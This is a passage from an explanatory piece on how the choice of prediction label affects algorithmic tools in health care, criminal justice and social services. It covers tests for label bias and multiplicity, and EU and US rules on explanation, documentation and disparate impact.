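If the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when software judges whether a photo breaks a rule, only outcome measurement error matters. If it can, the record should also specify which decision the forecast assumes. An office that hands out help usually needs to predict a person's risk without that help. A bank needs to predict the risk if it makes the loan, and a bail court needs to predict the risk if it releases the person.

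Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment proposed by other researchers. The team imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. For example, a model that predicted jail bookings perfectly would still rank a homeless person higher for sleeping in a heavily policed park. Improving the model would not fix that, so the team should consider a different label.

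A checklist can expose an assumption that nobody had noticed. Guerdan and colleagues catalogued published methods for combining human and machine judgement and found that five treated the label and the construct as the same thing. But a checklist doesn't measure the size of each bias, and the quality of the answers depends on how much the team knows about how officials made past decisions.

### Step 2: Train a model for each label and compare whom it selects

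Suppose the county has three free places and ten applicants. The table shows invented predictions, in per cent, for the housing tool's three labels.

| Applicant | Mental health care | Jail | Emergency visits | Sum | Labels that select the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 45 | 120 | All three |
| B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 80 | Mental health care, emergency visits |
| C | 30 | 6 | 10 | 46 | Mental health care |
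| D | 8 | 32 | 12 | 52 | Jail |
| E | 10 | 28 | 9 | 47 | Jail |
| F | 9 | 10 | 34 | 53 | Emergency visits |
| G | 27 | 25 | 31 | 83 | None |
| H | 12 | 14 | 15 | 41 | None |
| I | 7 | 12 | 8 | 27 | None |
| J | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | None |

Applicant A gets a place under every label, but for five of the ten applicants (B, C, D, E and F) the result depends on the label. Ranking applicants by the sum of their three predictions selects A, G and B. G comes fourth on all three labels, so no single label selects G, but G has the second-highest sum.

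Watson-Daniels and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal measure of target multiplicity. They combine the predictions p₁, p₂ and p₃, after putting them on a common scale, into a weighted score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one prediction is the same as choosing that label. *Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of people who get a place under some weights but not under others. In the table it is 60%, made up of G and the five people whose result already depended on the label. A is a *stable* selection, who gets a place whatever the weights, and H, I and J never get one.

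The researchers applied the measure to the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, using total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels. They fitted a linear model to predict each label and compared the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model. As in the original experiment, the models differed much more in the share of Black patients they selected than in how much cost and illness the selected patients accounted for. They then searched for the weighted mix of labels that would select the most Black patients. This mix put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost, so it was almost the same as using chronic conditions alone.

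Selection can also change when the label stays fixed, because many slightly different models predict the same label almost equally well but don't all select the same people. In the paper's measurements, only about 1% to 2% of the patients selected by the best model for a label would lose their place under some other model of nearly equal accuracy. Multi-target ambiguity, which measures how many patients' results depend on the choice of weights, was nearly 5%. By the paper's definitions, the 5% is a share of all patients and the smaller figures are shares of the selected patients, so the gap is wider than it looks. With 1,000 patients and 30 places, the choice of weights would decide the result for nearly 50 people, while switching between models for one label would displace at most about one.

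Selection was more stable when the programme was larger. With places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every set of weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard such stability as a strong justification for a decision, but it justifies the decision only relative to the labels on the list. In the housing example, all three labels record contact with hospitals or jails. If J is seriously ill but avoids both, J is not selected under any set of weights, and the comparison does not reveal the mistake.

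The team can also test each of these models on the labels it wasn't trained on, a check that Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*. If a model trained on emergency visits also predicts deaths and hospital stays well, that is some evidence that emergency visits reflect illness, unless the labels share a fault.

### Step 3: Test whether the score predicts something it should not

A test for depression should not mainly detect anxiety, even though the two often occur together. This requirement is called discriminant validity, one of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*, turns it into a statistical test for risk scores. The developer names an outcome that the score is meant to predict and one that it should not mainly predict, such as race, sex or another illness, then tests whether the score predicts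 the intended outcome better than the other one.

The scores first have to be converted into probabilities. The developer fits a separate curve for each outcome, using cases set aside for this purpose. Suppose a student's admission score implies a 70% chance of above-median grades and a 60% chance of being male, and the student is a man with above-median grades. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.3² = 0.09 for grades and 0.4² = 0.16 for sex. The difference for this student is:

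Δ = loss on the unintended outcome − loss on the intended outcome = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07

The null hypothesis is that the average of Δ across all students is zero or less, meaning that the score predicts sex at least as well as it predicts grades. The score passes if the test rejects this hypothesis. When there are several intended outcomes, the test instead ranks the losses for each person from smallest to largest. With three intended outcomes and one unintended one, the unintended outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the score predicted all four equally well. The score passes if the unintended outcome's average rank is significantly higher than 2.5.

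Coston tried this on records of US law students. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which it predicted worst of all the outcomes for 45.7% of students and best for only 2.4%. It failed the test for race, which it predicted best for 91%.

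That 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the students in the data were White. If the scores were random, calibration would give every student a 93% predicted chance of being White and a 50% predicted chance of above-median grades. Coston's ranking used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The loss would be 0.07 for a White student's race and 0.69 for any student's grades. Race would therefore be ranked as better predicted than grades for 93% of students, even though the scores contained no information about either.

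Other evidence from the same study does support the conclusion. Given one White and one non-White student chosen at random, the model scores the White student higher 89% of the time, a figure that does not depend on how many students are White. The equivalent figure for first-year grades, the label the model was trained on, is 63%. A fairer version of the test might compare how much better the score predicts each outcome than that outcome's average does.

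Coston also tested whether COMPAS predicts a new arrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25, and COMPAS failed. Using age as an input may be acceptable, but a court would want the score to do more than pick out young defendants. The imbalance between outcomes affects this result too, because being under 25 was much rarer than a new arrest. The result for race was borderline (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025 after correcting for two tests).

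Coston stresses that a failure is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small to show a difference. A pass doesn't validate the label either. A score can predict arrests much better than race even if arrests are a poor measure of offending. If a score fails, Coston advises developers to reconsider the problem they set the model, because adjusting the model until it passes would make the result meaningless.

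### Step 4: Calculate how much label error would overturn a finding

Before relying on a finding that a tool is fair or unfair, developers can work out how wrong the labels would have to be to reverse that finding. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*.

Suppose a tool flags 300 of the 1,000 defendants in one group as high risk. Police later arrest 150 of those 300, and 100 of the other 700. According to the records, 750 people did not reoffend and the tool wrongly flagged 150 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. Now suppose that another 50 people reoffended without being arrested. There are then only 700 people who did not reoffend, and the true rate depends on who the 50 are:

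- If the tool flagged all 50, the false positive rate is 100/700, or 14%.
- If it flagged none of them, the rate is 150/700, or 21%.

If a second group has accurate labels and a false positive rate of 17%, the tool appears harsher on the first group, based on the records. Fifty unrecorded reoffenders in the first group could reverse that finding.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived limits of this kind for several fairness measures and applied them to COMPAS. COMPAS appeared to be calibrated, but if 4% of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, it might not be, depending on those defendants' scores. At 7%, it would fail the calibration test whatever their scores.

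To keep the mathematics simple, the main analysis assumed that police made no wrongful arrests and caught every Black defendant who reoffended. The 4% can also be read as how much larger the share of hidden reoffenders is among White defendants than among Black defendants. A larger share among White defendants is plausible for drug offences but doubtful for violent ones, so a court concerned about violence should also run the calculation with the larger share among Black defendants.

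Sensitivity analysis can also cast doubt on a finding of unfairness. A tool that researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. But if just 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped detection, the tool could have been calibrated.

These are limits on what is possible, and some of the cases behind them are contrived. In one version of the COMPAS test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to break calibration, but only if all 20 had a score of 8. With a limit on how many could be hidden at each score, it took 30. Analysts can narrow the limits further by assuming more about who escapes arrest, but they cannot confirm those assumptions from the records.

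In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built software that extends this approach to other kinds of bias. Each of the 14 datasets they examined, all commonly used to test fairness methods, had at least one of three problems: a flawed proxy, missing people or outcomes, or past decisions that had changed the outcome. About 60% had all three. In one dataset, errors in 5% of labels combined with 5% of the population missing could move a common measure of unfairness from near zero to its maximum.

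Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, was the fairness measure least affected by these problems because it doesn't use the outcome. For the same reason, it can't show whether a hospital selected the right patients. Measures of how often a positive prediction proves correct were the most affected. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make the results look more secure than they are, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time.

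### Step 5: Collect a better measure for a small sample

To find out how large the label error is, the organisation needs a better measure for at least some people, such as a medical examination, a survey or a careful reading of the case file. None of the earlier steps can determine the size of the error.

The sample should be chosen at random. If doctors examine only patients who already attend the clinic, the sample will leave out the patients whose illness is most likely to be missing from the records. Even in a random sample, some patients may decline, and they may differ from those who accept.

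A simple random sample may include too few of the patients a programme would select. If the programme takes the top 3%, a sample of 500 will contain only about 15 such patients. The hospital can sample more heavily from patients near the cut-off, as long as it records each patient's chance of being drawn and weights the results accordingly.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, review methods for combining such a sample with labels from an AI model. Suppose a county wants to know how many of 10,000 case notes mention untreated illness. A language model labels all of them and finds it in 20%. Experts then read a random 400. Among those 400, the model finds untreated illness in 80 notes and the experts find it in 56. The correction is:

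corrected rate = model's rate in all notes + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

= 20% + (56 − 80)/400 = 14%

The experts' labels alone would also give 14%, but less precisely. If the model and the experts disagree on 32 of the 400 notes, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points for the corrected rate and 3.4 for the experts' labels alone. The correction works however biased the model is, because the sample measures the bias directly, but a worse model leaves a wider margin. *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* (Duan and Pelger, 2026) applies a related method to news sentiment and stock returns and reports a margin about half as wide as the one from human labels alone.

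A few hundred cases are usually enough to estimate average label error, compare a few candidate labels or decide whether a feature does harm. Comparing groups takes more cases. If doctors examine 250 patients from each of two groups and find that 60% of one and 50% of the other need extra care, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. Studying rare outcomes takes even larger samples. If 2% of children suffer serious harm, a random sample of 500 will include about 10 of them, too few to train a model on. Correcting the average also doesn't correct each person's label. The county would know that about 600 too many notes had the label, but not which ones.

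A better measure may also be unavailable. Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, note that economists typically lack the extensive data that such corrections require, and they describe methods that work without it. But Dell and Rambachan explain that without a random sample, the result depends on assumptions about how the AI model errs, and those errors can change with the kind of document.

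### When a second label can reveal bias in the first

Organisations that cannot collect a new measure often have another recorded outcome to check against. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when testing a score's calibration on a label is informative about its calibration for the construct, which a team cannot test directly.

By one definition, a label is unbiased if it relates to the construct in the same way in every group. Suppose the construct is illness. If the label results from illness, equally ill people must have the same chance of receiving it, whichever group they belong to. If the label comes before illness and helps cause it, people with the same label must have the same chance of illness in every group. The table shows what a team can infer from each kind of label.

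| Label used for the check | If the groups differ at the same score | If they do not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, and a result of the construct | The groups also differ on the construct | Inconclusive: a noisy label may hide a difference |
| Unbiased, and a cause of the construct | Inconclusive | The groups do not differ on the construct either |
| Biased | Inconclusive | Inconclusive, but often a warning sign |

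The hospital algorithm that predicted cost belongs in the bottom-right cell. Mhasawade and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the same synthetic patient records, treating cost as the biased label and chronic conditions as the unbiased one. They first trained a model to predict cost without using race. Among patients with the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at cost might add race to the model to close the cost gap. When the researchers added race, the gap in cost nearly disappeared, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. This fits the poorer results of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' fuller cost model, which also included race.

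The method depends on having at least one unbiased label, and nobody can tell from the data alone which label that is. If two labels give conflicting results, either could be the biased one. Someone who knows the setting has to explain why equally ill patients would have the same chance of receiving the label. Even the count of chronic conditions might be biased. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

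Correcting a biased label requires more knowledge than detecting the bias, because developers need to know how often the label misses real cases and how often it includes false ones in each group. They can estimate these rates by applying a better measure to a random sample. Without such a sample, they have to assume the rates.

### When new labels cost almost nothing

Teams that trained one model per label used to be limited to the outcomes in their database. A language model can now read thousands of case notes and create a new label from any written definition. A team could have it label each note for "serious neglect", then change a few words in the definition and have another label the same day.

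Dell and Rambachan compare this with the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of versions of an analysis and report the one they liked. People can now run the same search earlier, when they choose the measure. Dell and Rambachan cite a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies, in which rewording the prompt a few times was enough to make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

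A developer who can choose among several labels could use that choice to make a tool look fair. Suppose a tool treats two groups unequally, but each candidate label has a 5% chance of hiding the gap by luck. If the developer tries 20 labels and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hides the gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A regulator who sees only that label can't know about the other 19. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone, since people tend to prefer labels that are easy to predict and are tempted by results that let a project continue.

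Agreement among several AI models is not much protection against error. Dell and Rambachan note that leading models have similar designs and overlapping training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Cheap labels can also help if the team decides how to judge them before seeing the results. In their lecture slides *Construct Validity* (2026), Dell and Rambachan suggest first stating the conditions a good measure should meet. For example, a measure of serious neglect might have to correlate at least 0.3 with later injuries and no more than 0.2 with family income, and be clearly higher in cases that experienced workers judged severe. The team keeps every candidate measure that meets these conditions and reports the range of results across them.

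If 4 of 12 definitions of neglect meet the conditions, and these would give one group between 18% and 27% of the places, the team reports that range instead of a single figure. A wide range means that the conditions do not determine who should get a place. The team still has to defend the thresholds, and a few conditions based on well-measured facts are more useful than many doubtful ones. The team also has to keep checking after launch, because a measure that describes cases accurately can stop doing so once decisions depend on it. For example, caseworkers who learn that certain words in their notes raise a family's priority may start using those words more often.

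### Choosing the construct

An organisation has to decide what it wants to measure before it can use any of these tests. Dell and Rambachan similarly argue that AI can draft definitions and test what they imply, but cannot determine which one fits the question.

The county with three free places could offer them to the people in most danger, the people housing would help most, or the people who have waited longest. Even if the county could predict every applicant's danger and benefit exactly, it would still have to decide which group to put first.

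## Documenting the choice and opening it to challenge

Applicants who don't get a place may disagree with the county about who should come first. They can effectively challenge its choice only if three conditions are met. The county must disclose which outcome it predicts. It must record which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Someone with standing, such as an applicant, a court or a regulator, must be able to get the label changed. A label that meets all three conditions is *contestable*.

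Documenting a choice and opening it to challenge each achieve little alone. Anyone can look up how the Public Safety Assessment defines failure to appear, but a defendant who thinks it a poor measure of flight can usually only ask the judge to give the score less weight. At CarCorp, which sold car-finance leads, even a regulator with the power to order a new label would not have known that staff had first wanted to predict dealers' decisions.

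### Why explaining a score leaves the label unquestioned

Organisations often respond to complaints by explaining the person's score. Suppose a hospital selects patients whose predicted cost is at least $13,000, using this invented formula:

predicted cost = $2,000 + $1,500 × chronic conditions + 0.5 × last year's costs

Maria has five chronic conditions, but her care cost only $5,000 last year because she struggled to get appointments. James has three, and his care cost $14,000. His predicted cost is $13,500 and hers is $12,000, so he gets a place and she doesn't.

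The hospital tells Maria that her score was low mainly because her care cost little last year, which lets her check the figure. If she finds a missing $600 bill, her score rises by $300 and she still doesn't get into the programme. The hospital could also tell her that another $2,000 of spending last year would have changed the result. Both explanations are true, but neither justifies ranking patients by cost in a programme for sick people.

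*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people tend to treat as one. The *trainer* uses past cases and a chosen outcome to produce the *screener*, which scores new people. The explanation Maria received describes the screener. The hospital chose the label earlier, when it set up the trainer, so changing her data cannot show her how another label would have affected her score.

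Individual explanations are still useful because they expose errors in features. An advocate who collected 200 explanations like Maria's might also start to suspect a problem with the label. But the hospital cannot fix the label for Maria alone. Correcting her bill changes only her score, while changing the label would re-rank everyone. Some patients would lose their places, and they have no part in her complaint. A challenge to a label therefore needs a body that can decide for the whole group, such as a court, a regulator or a review panel.

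### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

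According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the ruling requires the firm to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. The firm does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

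On a generous reading, the "principles" include the label. A customer who learns that the score predicts 90 days without payment could then challenge the label for counting people who withheld payment over a wrong bill. But the summary of the ruling focuses on the person's own data, and a firm could probably comply without explaining why it chose that outcome or which others it considered.

The right is also limited because it comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and applies to automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, under a 2023 judgment. A phone company that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it. A hospital whose doctors review each patient might not, although doctors in the US care programme corrected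 few of the algorithm's mistakes.

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that covers more of these advisory tools. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if the decision was based on the output of certain high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc points out that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

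The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone its right to an explanation. They did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before those rules apply. The phrase "main elements of the decision" also has the same weakness as the hospital's answer to Maria, because an organisation could list the features that mattered most without defending the label.

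### What developers in Europe will have to document

The AI Act's documentation duties apply more directly to the choice of label. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must have data management practices that cover design choices and assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against any they find.

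The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file to include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is meant to optimise for, how the developers labelled the data, and why the performance measures are appropriate.

For the US care programme, the file would have to include the fact that the model was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year, and an assumption such as that patients who need more care cost more. An inspector could then ask whether this assumption holds equally for Black and White patients, and the hospital's records show that it does not.

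The file is not explicitly required to list the labels that the developers rejected. "Rationale" arguably calls for some comparison, but a developer could truthfully have written that cost was available, objective and standard in the industry. The duty to look for bias is harder to meet, because testing the cost label only against cost would have shown almost no racial gap. Whether such a test counts as an adequate search will depend on technical standards and on how strictly authorities read the law.

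EU lawmakers postponed the duties partly because those standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

If an organisation puts a system into use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private ones have no such deadline. This exemption could discourage a company from correcting a bad label. Suppose a private insurer has ranked patients by cost since 2026. It may never have to write the file if it keeps that label, but switching to illness in 2028 may well count as a significant change and trigger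 the full duties.

Maria cannot ask to see the file either. The regulation gives access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, when they need it for their work. They must request it from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that oversees the AI Act in their country. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities they need. It also notes that companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million may use a simplified version of the file.

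Testing a label for bias also requires data on race, health or religion, which EU law normally restricts. The 2026 regulation lets developers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not share it with anyone else on that basis, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits protect privacy but make it harder for outsiders to repeat the developer's test. The racial bias in the US care programme came to light because outside researchers had both the scores and the patients' race.

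### A different label as a legal alternative in the United States

US discrimination law offers a more direct route to changing a label. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. In a disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, the applicant must first show the disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would also meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

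A different label can be such an alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a data-entry firm that could measure workers' output by the data they enter or the hours they work. Measuring hours may favour men if women do more at home. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 jobs. A model that predicts hours selects 35 men and 15 women, while one that predicts data entered selects 27 men and 23 women. If both groups would enter the same amount of data, a rejected woman has a good argument that the firm should use data entered as the label.

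The experiment with three labels for the care programme produced evidence of this kind. Using chronic conditions instead of total cost as the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black and barely changed how much avoidable cost the selected patients accounted for. But an applicant or patient can rarely make this comparison without the organisation's data, so the argument depends on what the organisation has kept and what a court makes it disclose.

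Federal agencies have pulled back from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue employers under Title VII. The change matters more for organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many courts and police forces. Title VI of the Act covers these organisations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules on race issued under it. A patient therefore has little chance of using those rules to challenge a label unless the agencies act.

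In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that deals specifically with "patient care decision support tools". Its main duties on these tools took effect in May 2025. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

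The rule directs attention to a tool's input features. The algorithm that predicted cost left out race but included age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. Staff reviewing it might then have checked how it treated women and older patients, although the racial bias came from the label. The rule also generally bans discrimination through such tools, whatever their inputs. To comply with that ban, a hospital has to look at what each tool predicts, but the duty to identify tools does not prompt it to do so.

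### The case for making developers justify themselves

Under all these laws, an organisation can usually start using a system without first showing outsiders that its label is sound. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, want organisations to have to show this before they use the system. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction.

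Their opening example is a fictional state that stops setting a minimum driving age and instead licenses teenagers whose predicted risk of an accident is low. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as a proxy for risk, and the improvement in safety turns out much smaller than they expected. Wang and colleagues argue that most real applications are no better and that people have simply got used to them. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

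1. Developers promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. A system that exercises power over people must at least deliver what its developers promised.
2. Seven shortcomings undermine those promises, and they arise from modelling steps that all such systems share.
3. All seven affect each of eight important systems now in use.
4. Developers cannot remove them by technical means without losing what makes the approach attractive.
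5. New systems will therefore probably have the same shortcomings.

Predictive decision systems should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer or the organisation using them shows otherwise. Critics should not have to prove that each system causes harm.

The table gives the seven shortcomings with examples from the paper.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will drop out because of a move to another city gains little from extra help |
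| The label differs from the construct | Student ratings stand in for a tutor's performance |
| The training cases differ from the people the system scores | Courts across the US use a tool that its developers built from a small sample in Ohio |
| Many social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment |
| Errors differ between groups, and fairness measures conflict | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates although its scores were calibrated |
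| People cannot effectively contest decisions | Defendants cannot correct wrong criminal records in COMPAS |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants copy keywords from the advertisement into their CVs |

The mismatch between label and construct directly undermines two of the promises, accuracy and fairness, because a system can achieve both on its label without achieving either on the construct. Wang and colleagues accept that social scientists also rely on proxies, but social scientists mostly study averages, whereas these systems are used to make decisions about individuals. A survey of 10,000 people can tolerate many random errors because they tend to cancel out, but that doesn't help someone who is kept in jail because of an error in their own case.

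The developer's aim may differ from the public's. If a police force wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while residents want safer roads, even a perfect record of tickets would be the wrong label for the residents' purpose.

#### How well the premises hold up

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible case studies. They chose eight systems that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Optum's Impact Pro. They then checked each system for the seven shortcomings and found some evidence of every one in all eight systems.

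In 34 of those cases, however, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. They had concrete evidence of a mismatch between label and construct for three of the eight systems. They attribute many of the gaps in evidence to companies' secrecy, which is plausible and supports their demand for disclosure. But they drew their objections from past controversies, some involving the same systems, so finding those objections again is weaker support than a test on new systems would be.

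The fourth premise is the least convincing for labels. Some mismatch will always remain, but its size matters. For example, adding health to Impact Pro's cost label removed most of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. The new model still used machine learning to predict individuals' futures, and it was no harder to run. Wang and colleagues discuss repairs, such as simpler models and methods that estimate the effect of a decision, but say each moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimization. If a repaired system no longer meets that definition, the premise becomes hard to refute.

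Their objection about contestability applies more to individual appeals than to reviews of a label. They argue that explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes so much work that it uses up the promised savings, and they judged that none of the eight systems offered enough of either. If 500 people appeal each year and each appeal takes two hours, the appeals take 1,000 hours a year. A review of the label by ten people over a 40-hour week would take 400 hours, cover everyone the system scores, and might not need repeating for several years.

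The alternatives that Wang and colleagues propose also require someone to choose a measure. One is a partial lottery, in which an office draws at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. This avoids treating small differences in score as meaningful, but the office still has to define the standard. Another is a simple rule based on categories such as age or income. Such a rule is easier to understand than a model, but age can be as poor a proxy for need as cost is. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

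Wang and colleagues' conclusion about the burden of justification can be supported without assuming that these systems are illegitimate by default. The developer has the data and can train a model on a second label in an afternoon, while outsiders may need years to get access, if they get it at all. So it makes sense to require the developer to run the comparison. How much evidence to require could depend on factors that Wang and colleagues list, including how severe the consequences are and whether the person can go elsewhere. A travel company that predicts who wants a holiday would need to provide very little evidence, far less than a court that jails people.

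### The case that algorithms expose the choice

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people whom algorithms replace also have targets, but nobody can inspect those targets. A manager who hires "good workers" may lie about what "good" means or may not know, since people often make up reasons for a choice afterwards. Without a clear target, a court finds it very hard to tell whether a gap in hiring between men and women comes from discrimination.

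An algorithm has to be trained to predict a precisely defined outcome, so a police force that wants to predict which applicants will make good officers must decide whether "good" means making arrests or building trust with residents. If it ranks applicants by predicted arrests, it will fill the force with people who make arrests. Once the force has written its choice into the training code, critics can examine it, rerun the training with another outcome and measure how large a gap the choice produces. They can't run the same test on a manager who picks applicants by judgment.

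They say this claim holds only if the law makes organisations store the training data and other components and open them to examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also limit the claim to systems that stay fixed long enough to inspect. Some online systems retrain so often that companies may not keep a copy of each version. Labels from a language model raise a similar difficulty, because rewriting the prompt or updating the model can change the label while its name stays the same.

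The hospital study supports them. Researchers could retrain the algorithm on other labels, but they could not find out why the doctors had passed over sicker patients.

A label is harder to challenge when an agency keeps it secret or describes it inaccurately. The IRS keeps the details of its audit selection confidential, so researchers had to infer from audit rates and public documents that it was looking mainly for overclaimed credits. Allegheny County published its label, but its web page described a prediction of removal from home as a prediction of harm.

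People with access to an algorithm can therefore inspect its label, but the reasons for choosing that label can stay as hidden as a manager's reasons, as they would have at CarCorp. Written reasons are not fully reliable either, since few analysts in the experiment with AI agents mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated. A record made when the label is chosen, listing the options and who suggested them, would be more informative than an explanation written after a complaint.

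The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues concede that formalising a decision makes discrimination easier to see, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the weak point of algorithms is the people who build them. However, Kleinberg and colleagues compare the algorithm with biased and unaccountable human decisions, and would allow it under good record-keeping rules, while Wang and colleagues compare it with its developers' promises and want the justification before anyone uses it. An agency that already relies on staff hunches has some reason to accept Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, but an agency introducing predictions where a simple public rule works well has much less.

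### Patients and the kidney allocation rules

Disclosure and records let people object to a label after an organisation has chosen it, but people can also take part in choosing it. In the 2000s, the US transplant network considered ranking patients for donated kidneys by a score called Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), which estimated how many years of life a transplant would add. The score was meant to predict benefit, which the hospital programme's labels did not measure.

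The network discussed its plans for about a decade, holding public meetings and taking written comments from patients, surgeons and others. Critics of LYFT objected that it favoured the young. If a transplant would add 15 years to a 25-year-old's life and 5 years to a 60-year-old's, the younger patient would rank higher even if the older one had waited far longer.

Wang and colleagues report another objection that was one reason for the proposal's rejection. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant, so the score would give people with kidney disease less reason to look after themselves. Few people would damage their kidneys to move up a list. The objection is more persuasive as one about fairness, because someone who had worked for years to delay kidney failure would rank lower as a result.

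The rules that took effect in December 2014 gave predicted survival a much smaller role. The 20% of patients with the longest predicted survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily. The network also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later, which helped patients whose doctors had referred them late.

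The discussion changed the network's goal from adding the most years of life to balancing added years against time spent waiting. Nobody can say how much patients contributed to this change, because surgeons also took part and age discrimination law was a further reason not to favour the young. The process was slow, and patients who were too ill or too busy to attend meetings had less say. But a better statistical model would not have settled the disagreement, because the 60-year-old could accept every prediction and still object to the ranking.

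### A model record

The table shows a short record for a hospital with 1,000 places in a care programme. The numbers of places for Black patients come from the experiment with three labels, and the other details are invented. Unlike the European technical file, the record explicitly lists the rejected labels and the evidence that would reopen the choice. The hospital should complete the record before using the system and publish it in full, since it contains no personal patient data or trade secrets.

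| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 1,000 patients receive a dedicated nurse and extra appointments next year |
| Construct | Need for care over the next 12 months |
| Label | Number of chronic conditions that flare up within 12 months, according to diagnosis records |
| Main assumption | Equally ill patients are equally likely to have a recorded diagnosis |
| Rejected labels | Total cost: equally ill patients do not cost the same. Avoidable cost: it includes emergencies that nurses cannot prevent. Benefit from the programme: the hospital has no trial data yet |
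| Effect on selection | Black patients receive 267 places, compared with 210 under avoidable cost and 141 under total cost |
| Known faults | The label misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor and gives mild arthritis the same weight as kidney failure |
| Past decisions | The programme may have prevented flare-ups, so the team trained the model on patients outside it |
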